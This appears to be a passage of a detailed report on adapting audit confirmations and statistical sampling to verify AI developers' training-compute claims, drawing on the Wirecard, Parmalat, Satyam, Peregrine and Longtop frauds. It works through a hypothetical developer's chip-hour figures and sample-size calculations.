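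Suppose the developer rents all 100,000 chips from one cloud provider. The auditor first chooses the items to confirm and the assertions they support. The number of chips and the hours they were available would support occurrence, and a list of every account the developer holds would support completeness. AS 2310 requires the auditor to choose the items, because a developer that chose them could steer the auditor away from a second account.

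The auditor then looks for someone who knows the answer. At a cloud provider, that is probably a person in billing or capacity planning rather than the sales manager who handles the developer's account. The auditor must also consider any sign that the confirming party is biased.

The auditor checks the address before sending the request. The FRC expects auditors to test some or all of the addresses, since a client could supply a mailbox that it controls, and forged confirmations have deceived auditors more than once. A compute auditor could take the provider's telephone number from its public filings, call the switchboard and ask for the right department.

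The auditor sends the request directly to the provider, and the provider replies directly to the auditor, without going through the developer. The PCAOB reports inspections in which company staff had sent or received the confirmations, and others in which auditors hadn't considered checking where an electronic reply came from. Warning signs include a reply that comes from an unexpected address, lacks a signature or contains no trace of the original request. Neither a telephone call nor a recorded video call counts as a confirmation, although the auditor may use either as a lead.

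Many banks answer auditors' requests only through an intermediary, a company that passes requests and replies electronically. The auditor then has to test the intermediary's protection against tampering, and may not use the intermediary if the client could override that protection. Compute has no established service of this kind, and the nearest substitute is the provider's billing portal. Under AS 2310, what an auditor sees on a bank's secure website counts as evidence but not as a confirmation, while the British proposal would count it as a confirmation. The FRC also warns that such access may show that figures are accurate without showing that they are complete. A billing portal shows only the accounts that a particular login can see, and the developer would supply that login.

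Replies often differ from the client's records for innocent reasons. If the provider reported 220.8 million chip-hours and the developer reported 216 million, the gap of 4.8 million would equal two days' use of the whole cluster. The provider may have counted from the day it handed over the chips, and the developer from the day it ran its first job. The auditor would still ask what ran on those two days, because a training run that started early would belong in the count.

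If the third party does not reply, the auditor writes again and then turns to alternative procedures, such as reading the contract, matching invoices to payments and comparing both with machine records. Most of these documents come through the developer, so they are weaker evidence than a direct reply. Where the information exists only outside the company, the FRC accepts no alternative, and the auditor has to consider how the missing evidence affects the audit opinion.

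The developer might also refuse to let the auditor write to a third party, perhaps because the two are renegotiating prices. Under the British proposal, the auditor has to ask for the reason, look for evidence that it is true and consider whether the refusal points to fraud. Some third parties will reply only with the developer's authorisation, so the audit contract should include it.

### Positive, negative and blank requests

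A positive request asks for a reply in every case. It usually states a figure ("our client's records show 216 million chip-hours") and asks whether the recipient agrees.

A negative request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, so the auditor can't tell agreement from an unopened letter. AS 2310 no longer allows auditors to rely on negative requests alone, and British auditors may not use them at all. According to *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, their remaining uses are mostly narrow, such as checking for understated retail bank deposits, where there are many small accounts. A developer has only a handful of compute suppliers, so an auditor can follow up with each of them.

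A blank request is a positive request that leaves out the figure. The recipient has to look it up and fill it in, so they can't sign without checking, but the extra effort means fewer people reply.

### How often confirmations reveal errors

In the late 1960s, Sauls's *On the Problems of Nonresponse and Improper Response to Confirmation Requests* identified two weaknesses in confirmation requests. Some recipients don't reply, and the auditor can't know whether those who do checked their records. Researchers measured both by sending requests that contained deliberate errors. The most useful of these experiments is in Yeary's *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (1975), which also summarises the earlier ones. The percentages below are the share of recipients who reported the error, with unanswered requests counted as misses.

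| Recipients | Planted error | Caught by positive requests | Caught by negative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of a Minnesota bank | Altered code number | 59% | 44% |
| Bank borrowers (Sauls) | Balance about 10% too high | 43% | Not tested |
| Customers of a fuel distributor | Small, typing-style errors | 51% if too high, 46% if too low | 44% if too high, 35% if too low |
| Credit union members | Balance 5% or 10% wrong | 29% | 17% |
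| Customers of a clothing store (Yeary) | Balance 5% or 20% wrong | 46% | 19% |

Yeary used the charge accounts of a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, and sent the letters in the name of a local accounting firm. Of 136 customers who received a positive request with a false balance, 63 corrected it, 42 confirmed it and 31 didn't answer, so 40% of those who replied confirmed a false balance. Customers corrected larger errors more often. They corrected 37 of the 69 balances that were wrong by 20%, but only 26 of the 67 that were wrong by 5%. The error that would matter for the invented developer is 24% of its reported chip-hours, which is closer to the 20% errors.

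Another 70 customers received blank forms, and 23 of them didn't reply, compared with 13 of the 70 who received a positive form with the correct balance. Sauls had found a wider gap among bank borrowers, with 54% ignoring blank forms and 28% ignoring forms that stated the balance. Yeary concluded that the positive form did better on every measure, but the comparison counted a customer who signed a correct balance without looking as a success. Of the 46 people who filled in a figure on the blank form, 8 got it wrong, but an auditor would have seen each of those as a mismatch to investigate. The 42 false confirmations would have looked like clean evidence. Yeary recommended blank forms where a company's controls are weak or the auditor has other reasons for doubt, and both conditions hold for a first compute audit.

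This evidence is old, and most of it comes from households with small debts. The clothing store's average balance was $73. A cloud provider that bills by the hour should be far more accurate once it checks its records. But businesses aren't necessarily more cooperative, since the fuel distributor's commercial customers replied less often than its household customers. The credit union experiment also found that people were better at catching errors that went against them. A provider loses nothing if a developer understates its compute but has paid its bill, so the provider may be less likely to catch that error.

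Newer research is inconclusive. The PCAOB found little data when it rewrote its confirmation standard, and it cites a study suggesting that response rates are falling. That study, *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2008), notes that auditors often see confirmations as among the most persuasive evidence they can get, although research has found that they work poorly for many assertions.

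### Who could confirm parts of a compute claim

Several companies hold records about a large cluster, each for its own reasons.

| Confirming party | What it should know | What it usually won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chip types, numbers, hours, outages and amounts billed | Which model the chips trained, and what the developer ran elsewhere |
| Data-centre landlord | Space and power capacity leased, and the dates of the lease | How many chips are in the racks, and what they do |
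| Chip seller | Chip types and numbers sold, delivery dates and addresses | Whether the chips are running, and whether the buyer has others from another dealer |
| Electricity supplier | Energy delivered to the site over time | Which machines used it, and for what |

Of the third parties an auditor could ask, the cloud provider knows the most. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should keep records of large AI customers and help governments verify what those customers report. At a minimum, they say, a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. From these it could probably learn to tell large-scale training from other work and to measure how much compute a workload used. It could not determine finer details, such as the training data or whether a developer ran a particular test, without access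 to the customer's code and data.

The provider probably couldn't confirm which model its chips trained. Suppose it classified 80 million chip-hours as large-scale training, and the developer's claim accounted for 64 million. The other 16 million would be slightly more than enough to take the model past 10^26 FLOP, but they might have trained a different model. The auditor would still know how many hours to ask about, and could compare the developer's explanation with dates and job sizes from outside the company.

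The other three parties mostly help to show that the cluster is the size the developer says. Their answers are stronger evidence together, because a developer that understated its chips would need the seller's deliveries, the landlord's lease and the provider's bill all to fit the smaller number. None of them can say how the developer divided its chip-hours between models.

### A blank request for the invented developer

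The request to the cloud provider would explain that the auditor is examining a statement about training compute, enclose the developer's authorisation, and ask for a signed reply to the auditor alone. It would then ask the provider to complete the following from its own records, without consulting the developer:

1. Every account that the developer, its subsidiaries or anyone acting for them held with you during the 90 days, and in the 30 days on either side.
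2. For each account, the type of chip and the number available on each day.
3. Chip-hours available, chip-hours billed and chip-hours lost to outages, with your definition of each.
4. Any readings of utilisation or power that you keep for these chips, with the method and the averaging period.
5. The start, end and size of every job that used more than 1,000 chips at once, if you record this.
6. Any capacity that you supplied free, on credit or in exchange for something other than money.
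7. Any agreement that changes the contract or limits the records you keep.
8. Any shares you hold in the developer, and any revenue you share with it.
9. The name and position of the person who produced these figures, and the system they came from.

The request leaves out the developer's figures of 100,000 chips, 216 million chip-hours and 35%. If the provider's figures match them, the match is useful evidence because the provider could not have copied them from the request. The developer's published total of 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP would not help the provider much either, since the size of the cluster can't be calculated from it.

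Item 1 matters most for completeness, because a subsidiary's account could easily hold the roughly 7,100 extra chips that would put the model over the threshold. Item 6 covers compute that never appears on an invoice, a real possibility when the provider is also an investor. Item 7 follows AS 2310, under which auditors consider confirming side agreements when they have reason to believe some exist. The 30 days on either side of the 90-day period test the cut-off, because a run that began before the period or continued after it would show up there.

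Items 4 and 5 are the most likely to go unanswered. A provider that rents out whole machines may not monitor what runs on them, and one that does may treat its readings as confidential to the customer. The auditor should accept a partial reply and record which answers are missing, because a missing answer to one item doesn't invalidate the others.

### Providers with a stake in the answer

A confirmation is less reliable when the party giving it isn't independent, and the largest cloud providers have close ties to the developers they serve. Anthropic's filings for its 2026 share offering show these ties. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models to their own customers through cloud marketplaces, which account for over 40% of Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was $33.2 billion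 in the first nine months of 2026, so if the share held throughout, over $13 billion came through the three companies. They also finance Anthropic and sell it computing power. As of early November, the filings didn't say how much Anthropic paid each provider or earned through each, or how much of its contracted capacity was in use.

An auditor who asked one of these providers to confirm Anthropic's compute would be asking a company that invests in Anthropic, distributes its models and supplies its compute. The provider could lose sales if legal duties delayed a new model. Google also has an opposing incentive, because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's and it might not mind Anthropic taking on extra duties. Anthropic might reasonably object to a competitor compiling a list of its largest jobs.

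AS 2310 doesn't disqualify a confirming party for having interests of its own, but the auditor has to consider what is known about the party's objectivity and use alternative procedures if no suitable party exists. Banks, for example, lend to the companies whose balances they confirm. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a check by a contractual counterparty as a second-party audit and see an acute potential for conflicts of interest in it. The same conflict exists in a confirmation, but it does less damage because the confirmation is one piece of evidence in somebody else's audit.

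How much a provider's possible bias towards the developer matters depends on the question. A provider that understated the hours it billed would contradict its own invoices and revenue, which its auditors examine, and it is unlikely to risk that to support a customer's compute claim. Free capacity leaves fewer records, and a friendly provider could favour the developer when judging whether a job "looked like training". The auditor can rely fairly heavily on the answers to items 2 and 3 but should look for other evidence to support the answers to items 5 and 6.

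Sending the request to the provider's finance department instead of its partnerships team would help a little, but a legal duty to reply would help more. Auditing standards bind auditors and don't require cloud providers to reply. The 2023 executive order, now revoked, had begun to move in this direction by requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers. A law requiring providers to answer compute auditors, with penalties for false answers, would address the problem of providers not replying and reduce the temptation to distort replies.

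### Developers that own their chips

When a developer rents cloud compute, the supplier counts the hours used, but a developer that buys its chips has no such supplier. The industry may be moving in that direction. Strauss and O'Reilly describe Anthropic as shifting from buying cloud services towards leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. A company that leases out equipment should know what it delivered and where, but it has less reason to know how many hours the equipment ran.

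If the invented developer owned its 100,000 chips, the seller could confirm the deliveries, and the auditor could multiply the chip count by the hours in the period to get the 216 million chip-hours. The landlord and the electricity supplier could confirm that the site was big enough and drew roughly the expected power. A lender that had taken the chips as security might hold its own list of them. But no outsider could confirm the 64 million chip-hours or the 35%, so for those the auditor would have to inspect the machines and extract the developer's logs. The auditor wouldn't write to sellers and landlords that the developer hadn't named. Finding them belongs to the separate search for unrecorded compute.

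Some developers are their own cloud provider. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that mostly supplies compute to itself, and they want providers' duties to apply to such companies so that none can avoid them by calling its usage internal. That would produce better records, but a signed reply from a company's infrastructure division still wouldn't be a confirmation, because the division is not a third party. An auditor should treat the reply as a statement by the developer.

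## How false confirmations deceived auditors at Wirecard and elsewhere

An auditor can send every confirmation request correctly and still be deceived if the person who answers lies or is the wrong person to ask. The best-known recent case is Wirecard, a German payments company in the DAX index of leading shares. Its financial statements showed €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia. EY, its auditor since 2009, gave it unqualified opinions for every year from 2014 to 2018, according to a court ruling printed in WPK Magazin (2026). In June 2020 the banks that supposedly held the money said Wirecard was not their customer.

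### The partner business in Asia

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and websites. It said three partner companies, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, did part of this work for it. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) is the most detailed public account of how the money was supposed to move. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of EY, in October 2019, after the Financial Times questioned whether the partners' customers existed.

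On paper, merchants paid a fee on each card transaction. Wirecard counted the full fee as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, which left the partner owing Wirecard the difference. But Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, for example when a cardholder got a refund. As security for that promise, the partners supposedly paid most of what they owed to a trustee, who kept it in a bank account on Wirecard's behalf. This gave Wirecard a business reason for having large profits but very little cash in its own accounts.

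According to the books, about €1 billion went to the trustee between 2016 and 2018. Another €85 million went into accounts whose bank statements KPMG could check, but those statements came from Wirecard Bank, part of the same group. In an internal spreadsheet obtained by the Financial Times, the three partners accounted for about half of Wirecard's 2016 revenue and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

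The newspaper tested this business by contacting the customers. Of 34 names in one partner's records, eight belonged to companies that had shut down, and 15 others said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of merchants. KPMG asked for a list of the merchants behind the labels for 2016 to 2018 but never received it.

### What EY accepted for 2016 to 2018

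The trustee's account was supposedly at a bank in Singapore. For several years EY did not ask the bank for crucial information about it, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). The evidence that the money existed was a series of letters from the trustee.

These letters gave a balance but no list of payments. Wirecard's accountants had no bank statements either, so each quarter they entered a single sum that brought the books up to the balance in the trustee's letter. KPMG found no discrepancies between the books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY, but this agreement was worthless as evidence because the accountants had taken their figures from the trustee.

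Writing to the trustee made some sense because the account was in the trustee's name, and the bank might have refused to answer EY without the trustee's permission. But EY could have asked for that permission, and a refusal would have been a warning sign. The trustee also needed checking. KPMG received no financial statements for it and no evidence that Wirecard had considered its reliability or conflicts of interest before appointing it.

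Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in its Wirecard audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of "public interest", though the ban exempted renewals. Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits* reports that five current and former EY auditors faced penalties of between €23,000 and €300,000. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the criminal trial of Wirecard's managers, said in court that EY could have handled the matter differently and that the fraud would then have come out more than a year earlier.

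After a KPMG partner testified to the parliamentary inquiry, Jens Zimmermann, a Social Democrat on the inquiry, said that "a proper annual audit would have exposed the Wirecard fraud", according to The New Zealand Herald. The inquiry also appointed an auditor, Martin Wambach, to examine EY's work. He concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' oral assurances on important questions.

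EY says it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner. In 2020 it blamed an elaborate deception by people in several countries, and bank employees do seem to have taken part by then. That defence is weaker for the earlier years, when asking the Singapore bank would have tested the balance, unless someone there had also been willing to lie.

### KPMG's special investigation

KPMG asked for statements and confirmations from the bank itself. By then the trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard, and KPMG learned that the trustee no longer answered the company's enquiries. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and never delivered others. Almost everything KPMG received was an electronic copy.

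Wirecard had told KPMG that no formal minutes existed of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. But on April 23, 2020, four days before the date of its report, KPMG received minutes of those meetings from EY. KPMG did not claim that anyone had forged them, and it did not check the authenticity of documents that arrived after April 17. An auditor who receives records after being told they do not exist should at least find out when they were written.

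In 2018 Wirecard received €50 million that supposedly came from a trust account in Asia, and KPMG asked to see the authorisation for the transfer. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), Wirecard's head of accounting admitted that he had forged documents for the transfer in early 2020. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Their totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. Wirecard staff had told KPMG that in earlier years they accepted differences of up to 5% between the statements and the partners' payment data. KPMG had not finished its tests, but had so far found nothing that cast significant doubt on the data. In September 2026 Födisch said the court had found no indication that the partner business existed. If he is right, the records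 matched statements about business that never took place. If the same software produces a developer's job log and its reported total, the two could likewise match exactly without showing that either is accurate.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard treated this lack of evidence as a kind of clearance. On April 28, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) argued that the revenue had passed the test that applies in an ordinary annual audit, and cited the balance confirmations from partners and trustees.

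### The banks in the Philippines

In late 2019 a law firm took over as trustee on the old trustee's recommendation, but the board resolution appointing it is dated February 2020. The money had supposedly moved from Singapore to two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands.

KPMG received copies of account statements that showed an opening deposit of €1,000 in each of four accounts in early December 2019 and a much larger payment on December 16. None of the statements mentioned Wirecard. On March 4, 2020, KPMG's staff visited the two banks, and a branch employee at one said the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. EY then obtained confirmations from both banks, dated March 16 and 17, that named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners.

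KPMG saw only scans of these confirmations. It wanted the departments responsible for such enquiries to reply to it directly, but was told that the pandemic had delayed their replies. It therefore declined to judge whether the confirmations were reliable. This was right, because an employee at a genuine bank branch had just given KPMG the answer that Wirecard wanted.

In June the banks told EY that the documents were false. BDO said one of its marketing officers had falsified a certificate, and the Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on a document. On June 18 Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. Four days later its board said the money probably did not exist, as BTW Media recounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25.

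### What is proved in December 2026

The Munich Regional Court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated its assets. According to BTW Media, the court said it did not need to decide whether anyone had forged particular bank confirmations.

The criminal court has not yet ruled on who organised the fraud. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, has been on trial since December 2022 with two other former managers. He says the partner business was real and that others around Jan Marsalek, a board member who fled in 2020, diverted its profits without his knowledge. One of his co-defendants, Oliver Bellenhaus, has confirmed the main points of the prosecution's case. In September 2026 Födisch called Braun's theory speculation and said the court had found no evidence of the diversion, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. His remarks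 point towards a conviction. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to the news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026). Prosecutors have also charged Burkhard Ley, a former finance chief, with fraud and market manipulation, DW reports.

The civil claims against EY run into billions of euros. The Federal Court of Justice has ordered the firm to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator comprehensive information and access to its files, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. Bavaria's highest civil court ruled in February 2025 that, under the version of the law that applied, damages claims against an auditor did not belong in the investors' joint test case (BayObLG, *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025*, 2025). In a separate case, the Federal Court of Justice decided that a lower court should not have suspended a lender's suit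 against the auditor to wait for that test case, according to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026).

Shareholders can expect to recover little from Wirecard itself. About 50,000 of them had registered claims of €8.5 billion against an estate of €650 million, according to *BGH* (Fiedler, 2025), and the Federal Court ranked them behind ordinary creditors. The suits against EY therefore matter more to them.

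### Requests that pass through the client

The Wirecard fraud combined methods that had deceived auditors before. One earlier case was Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in December 2003. A Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands claimed to have about €3.95 billion at Bank of America, and its auditor, Grant Thornton, had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming it. Parmalat's staff had forged the letter with a scanner and a fax machine. By most accounts, the auditors had let Parmalat's mail room send their request. The fraud came out when Bank of America said it had no such account, after Parmalat had struggled to repay a €150 million bond. If the auditors had posted the request themselves to an address they had checked, the bank could have told them a year earlier that the account did not exist.

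Satyam, an Indian software company, did much the same. In January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed that about 50 billion rupees of its reported cash, roughly $1 billion, did not exist. US regulators found that auditors at PricewaterhouseCoopers' Indian affiliates had let Satyam's managers send and receive all the bank confirmations. They also found that some banks had replied directly to the auditors with much lower balances, and that the auditors had these replies on file but failed to pursue them.

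A compute auditor could make this mistake without noticing. If a cloud provider answers questions only from account holders, the auditor might ask the developer to open a support ticket and forward the reply. The developer then sends the request and receives the answer, which an employee can edit before forwarding it. The auditor should instead get the developer's written authorisation and contact the provider directly. If the provider insists on a ticket, the auditor can read it on the provider's own system during a call the auditor placed to the provider's switchboard.

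Parmalat and Satyam reported money that did not exist, which a simple enquiry to the bank could expose. A developer hiding chip-hours could instead rely on a genuine statement that leaves out one account. An omission looks more like an honest mistake than a forged balance does, and the person who signs the statement may be able to say that the question was unclear.

### False addresses

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, failed in July 2012. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, had stolen more than $200 million from customers over nearly 20 years. The firm claimed to hold over $220 million of customer money at US Bank, but the account contained about $5 million. Wasendorf had rented a post office box and given its address as the bank's. When the industry's regulator, the National Futures Association, wrote to the bank, he collected the letter, filled in the false balance and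 posted the reply.

The deception ended when the association switched to electronic confirmations, which went directly to the bank instead of through Wasendorf's post office box. A call to US Bank's head office to check the address would have exposed the deception years earlier. Wasendorf left a written confession and later received a 50-year prison sentence.

Faking an email address is cheaper than renting a post office box. A developer could register a web domain that differs from its provider's by one letter and give the auditor the address of an imaginary billing manager there. The auditor can guard against this by looking up the provider's contact details independently. Checking the domain's registration date takes a few minutes and would expose a domain created the month before the audit. The auditor can also ask for information that only the real provider can give, such as the reference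 numbers on the last three payments it received, and compare the answer with the developer's bank records.

### Insiders who give false answers

Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York, had a market value of about $1 billion when trading in its shares stopped in May 2011. Its auditor, a Chinese firm in the Deloitte network, had collected confirmations from the company's banks. During a second round of checks, bank staff told Deloitte that the earlier replies were false, and reported different deposit balances as well as large loans that Longtop had left out of its accounts. According to Deloitte's resignation letter, Longtop's managers then telephoned the banks to say that Deloitte wasn't their auditor, and tried to stop the auditors from taking their papers out of the building.

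Longtop never published corrected accounts, so the amount of missing cash is uncertain. A US court later entered a default judgment of about $882 million for its investors, but that figure measures their losses rather than the missing cash. Asking different people at the banks the same question exposed the fraud. The two Philippine banks exposed Wirecard's false documents in much the same way.

For compute, the obvious person to sign a false confirmation is a provider's account manager. Suppose the invented developer had 107,100 chips and reported 100,000. An account manager whose bonus depends on the developer renewing its contract signs a letter confirming 100,000 chips and no other accounts. The letterhead, email address and signature are genuine, but the manager has no authority to answer for the provider. The 7,100 unreported chips, running for 90 days, supply the 15.4 million chip-hours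 that take the model over the threshold.

The auditor can reduce this risk by asking who is authorized to sign for the provider and by sending the same question separately to its billing and capacity planning departments. An insider would then have to recruit a colleague in another department or alter the billing system. A senior executive could arrange both. In that case, the evidence most likely to contradict the reply would come from outside the provider, such as the chip seller's delivery records.

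### Substitutes for the reply the auditor needed

The trustee's letters at Wirecard did come from the trustee, but EY mistakenly treated them as a reply from the bank. People accept substitutes like this because they are easier to get and resemble what was requested. Wirecard offered KPMG several others, including screenshots of transaction volumes and statements written by the partners. KPMG rejected them as insufficient because they covered only Wirecard's dealings with each partner, not the chain of transactions behind those dealings.

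The closest equivalent in compute is a reseller that rents capacity from a large cloud operator and sells it on. Suppose the invented developer gets all its chips through a reseller, which confirms 216 million chip-hours but supplied 231.4 million. The developer may be the reseller's largest customer, and the cloud operator doesn't know who used the capacity it sold to the reseller. The auditor would need the reseller's permission to ask the operator how many chip-hours it delivered over the 90 days. If the operator's figure is 15.4 million higher, the reseller has to show which other customer used the extra chip-hours. If the reseller refuses permission, the auditor should give its confirmation no more weight than the developer's own claim.

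A developer might also offer substitutes that look more technical, such as an exported usage report, a screenshot of a dashboard or a script that its engineers wrote to total the hours. Each may be accurate, and an auditor can use them to plan further work, but they all come from the party making the claim. The size of a file is no evidence of where it came from, as Wirecard's 200 million transaction records showed.

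### Electronic confirmation platforms

Many auditors would say that electronic confirmation platforms have largely solved this problem. The platform's operator checks the identity of the audit firm and the bank before either can use the service. Once the client authorises a request, the platform sends it to the bank's designated staff, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on an address supplied by the client. The bank's reply returns through the same encrypted system.

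The Peregrine case is good evidence for this view, and a well-run platform should make false addresses and intercepted letters much rarer. The evidence from the other cases is more mixed.

| Case | Would a platform have exposed the fraud? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parmalat | Very probably | Bank of America would have received the request |
| Satyam | Probably | The banks would have answered the auditors directly, though the auditors had already failed to pursue some direct replies |
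| Peregrine | It did | The request no longer went to the false address |
| Longtop | Only if the right staff answered | Somebody at the banks had supplied false replies |
| Wirecard, 2016 to 2018 | No | The trustee could have logged in and confirmed the same balance |
| Wirecard, 2019 accounts | Probably, if both banks had joined | Branch employees would not have had authority to reply |

An electronic confirmation platform can establish that a reply came from a particular organisation, and often from an authorised person there, but not that the person told the truth or that the auditor asked the right organisation. Using a platform instead of paper would not have corrected EY's choice to ask the trustee rather than the bank, and it might have made the trustee's answer look more trustworthy than it was.

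The operator of a platform for confirming compute usage would also struggle to decide whom to admit. Banks have licences, so an operator can check an applicant against a public list. No comparable licence exists for selling chip-hours, so a reseller or a data centre company founded last year could register as a provider. The large clouds would be easy to identify, but some of them invest in the developers whose usage they would confirm. A platform would still be worth building for routine requests. Its operator should record whether each member owns or resells the chips and whether it has a financial interest in the customer, and show this to the auditor next to the reply.

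### Reforms after Wirecard

Germany responded with a law to strengthen financial market integrity, which took effect in July 2021. The law limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, restricts the consulting it can sell to audit clients, and removes the cap on an auditor's liability for gross negligence at listed companies. The ten-year limit would have done little at Wirecard, because EY began auditing the company in 2009 and could still have completed the 2018 audit, the last of the three for which the regulator penalised it.

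The change in supervision matters more for false confirmations. Before the scandal, a private body examined company accounts first, and the financial regulator, BaFin, stepped in only afterwards. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, criticised this arrangement in its *Fast track peer review report*. Since 2022 BaFin has examined accounts itself, and it can demand information from third parties and search premises. It can therefore order a German bank to answer, while an auditor can only ask a trustee to let the bank answer.

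A compute regulator would need the same power over cloud providers, resellers and data centre landlords. That power would stop at the border, as BaFin's does. Wirecard's money was supposedly in Singapore and Manila, where a German regulator depends on local authorities. Similarly, a developer that wanted to hide 7,100 chips could rent them from a company with no business in California.

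## Sampling compute records

A cloud provider can confirm how many chips the hypothetical developer rented, but only the developer's own records show what each chip was used for. Those records may contain millions of lines, so the auditor uses sampling, which means testing some of the lines and drawing a conclusion about the rest.

ISA 530 is the international standard on audit sampling. Its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection and that the auditor have evidence that the population is complete. For compute, the auditor would need to search separately for chips missing from the list being sampled. Auditors may pick items by judgement, but only a random sample lets them calculate sampling risk, the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than testing everything would.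 Non-sampling risk covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion, such as examining a false record and believing it, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

### Drawing records in proportion to size

Suppose the developer's 64 million chip-hours are logged as 10,000 jobs, and one job of 4 million chip-hours never ran. If the auditor picked 80 jobs with equal probability, the sample would include the false one less than 1% of the time.

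Financial auditors can sample money instead of invoices. They number every euro in a balance, pick euros at random and examine the invoice that contains each one, so an invoice for €1 million is a thousand times as likely to be picked as one for €1,000. This method, called monetary unit sampling, is still in regular use. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), GAO's guide to auditing US federal agencies, includes example paperwork for it that was revised in June. A compute auditor can use the same approach, known generally as size-weighted sampling, by numbering chip-hours, picking some at random and examining the job that contains each one.

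To find the sample size, suppose that M of the N chip-hours in the log are false. A random draw misses them with probability 1 − M/N, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − M/N)^n. When M is a small part of N, this is close to e^(−nM/N). An auditor who wants 95% confidence needs that probability to be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, nM/N has to be about 3, which gives the auditors' formula:

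sample size = population × reliability factor ÷ tolerable misstatement

The reliability factor here is 3.0. For 90% confidence ciferi gives 2.31, and the factor of 2 in the European audit regulators' example implies about 86%. These factors assume that the auditor expects no errors, and an auditor who expects some needs a larger sample. With tolerable misstatement at 2.4 million chip-hours, the sample is:

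64,000,000 × 3.0 ÷ 2,400,000 = 80

To choose the 80 records, the auditor selects every 800,000th chip-hour (64 million divided by 80) from a random starting point. If the start is 310,000, the auditor examines the jobs that contain chip-hours 310,000, 1,110,000, 1,910,000 and so on. Any job of 800,000 chip-hours or more is certain to be selected. ISA 530 requires the auditor to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the population. The same evaluation jobs often run every night, so a compute log may well have patterns, and the auditor should shuffle it before sampling.

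Large jobs come up more than once. Five jobs of 4 million chip-hours would each contain five of the chosen chip-hours, so the 80 draws would lead to only 60 different records. The PCAOB instead has auditors examine individually any item that could be materially wrong by itself and sample the rest. Here, auditors would examine the five large jobs and make 55 draws from the remaining 44 million chip-hours, again checking 60 records.

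### Jobs that the log understates

A job's chance of selection depends on its recorded size, so this method is much better at finding overstatement than understatement. A job that used 4 million chip-hours but is logged at 8,000 has a 1% chance of selection. The auditor can never select a job logged at zero, however large the sample.

More advanced statistics don't remove this limit. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu et al., 2023) presents a method that draws records in proportion to their reported value and stops once the estimate of the total error is precise enough. The method assumes that the error in a record can't exceed its reported value, which is true of a sale that never happened but not of a job that used 500 times the hours in the log.

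To test for omitted items, the PCAOB has auditors sample from a source that would include them. For compute, that source is the chips. When the concern is omission, the 80-record sample mostly tests for the wrong error, but it would still help a researcher who wants an accurate total, and it would show whether the log is reliable at all.

### Drawing chip-hours from outside the claim

Over the 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the developer's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. The auditor picks a chip and an hour at random. If that chip-hour is among the 64 million in the claim, the auditor sets it aside. Otherwise, the auditor asks what was running and traces the answer through the job record, the code and the files the job produced. A job logged at zero hours can still be selected this way because it occupied chips.

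The developer attributes 152 million chip-hours to other work. If 15.4 million of them really went into the model, enough to take it over 10^26 FLOP, they make up 10.1% of the 152 million. Each draw therefore misses the hidden work with probability 0.899, and n draws all miss it with probability 0.899^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit:

(1 − 0.101)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.899 ≈ 28.04

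The auditor needs 29 draws from the 152 million. About 30% of random draws from the whole grid would land in the claimed hours and not count toward the 29, so the auditor should expect to make about 41 draws in total.

Splitting the hidden work into 1,000 small jobs doesn't change this calculation, because the jobs still take up 10.1% of the chip-hours. The number of draws does depend on the size of the fleet. If the developer had a million chips, the same 15.4 million chip-hours would be only 0.7% of the unclaimed hours, and the auditor would need 407 draws.

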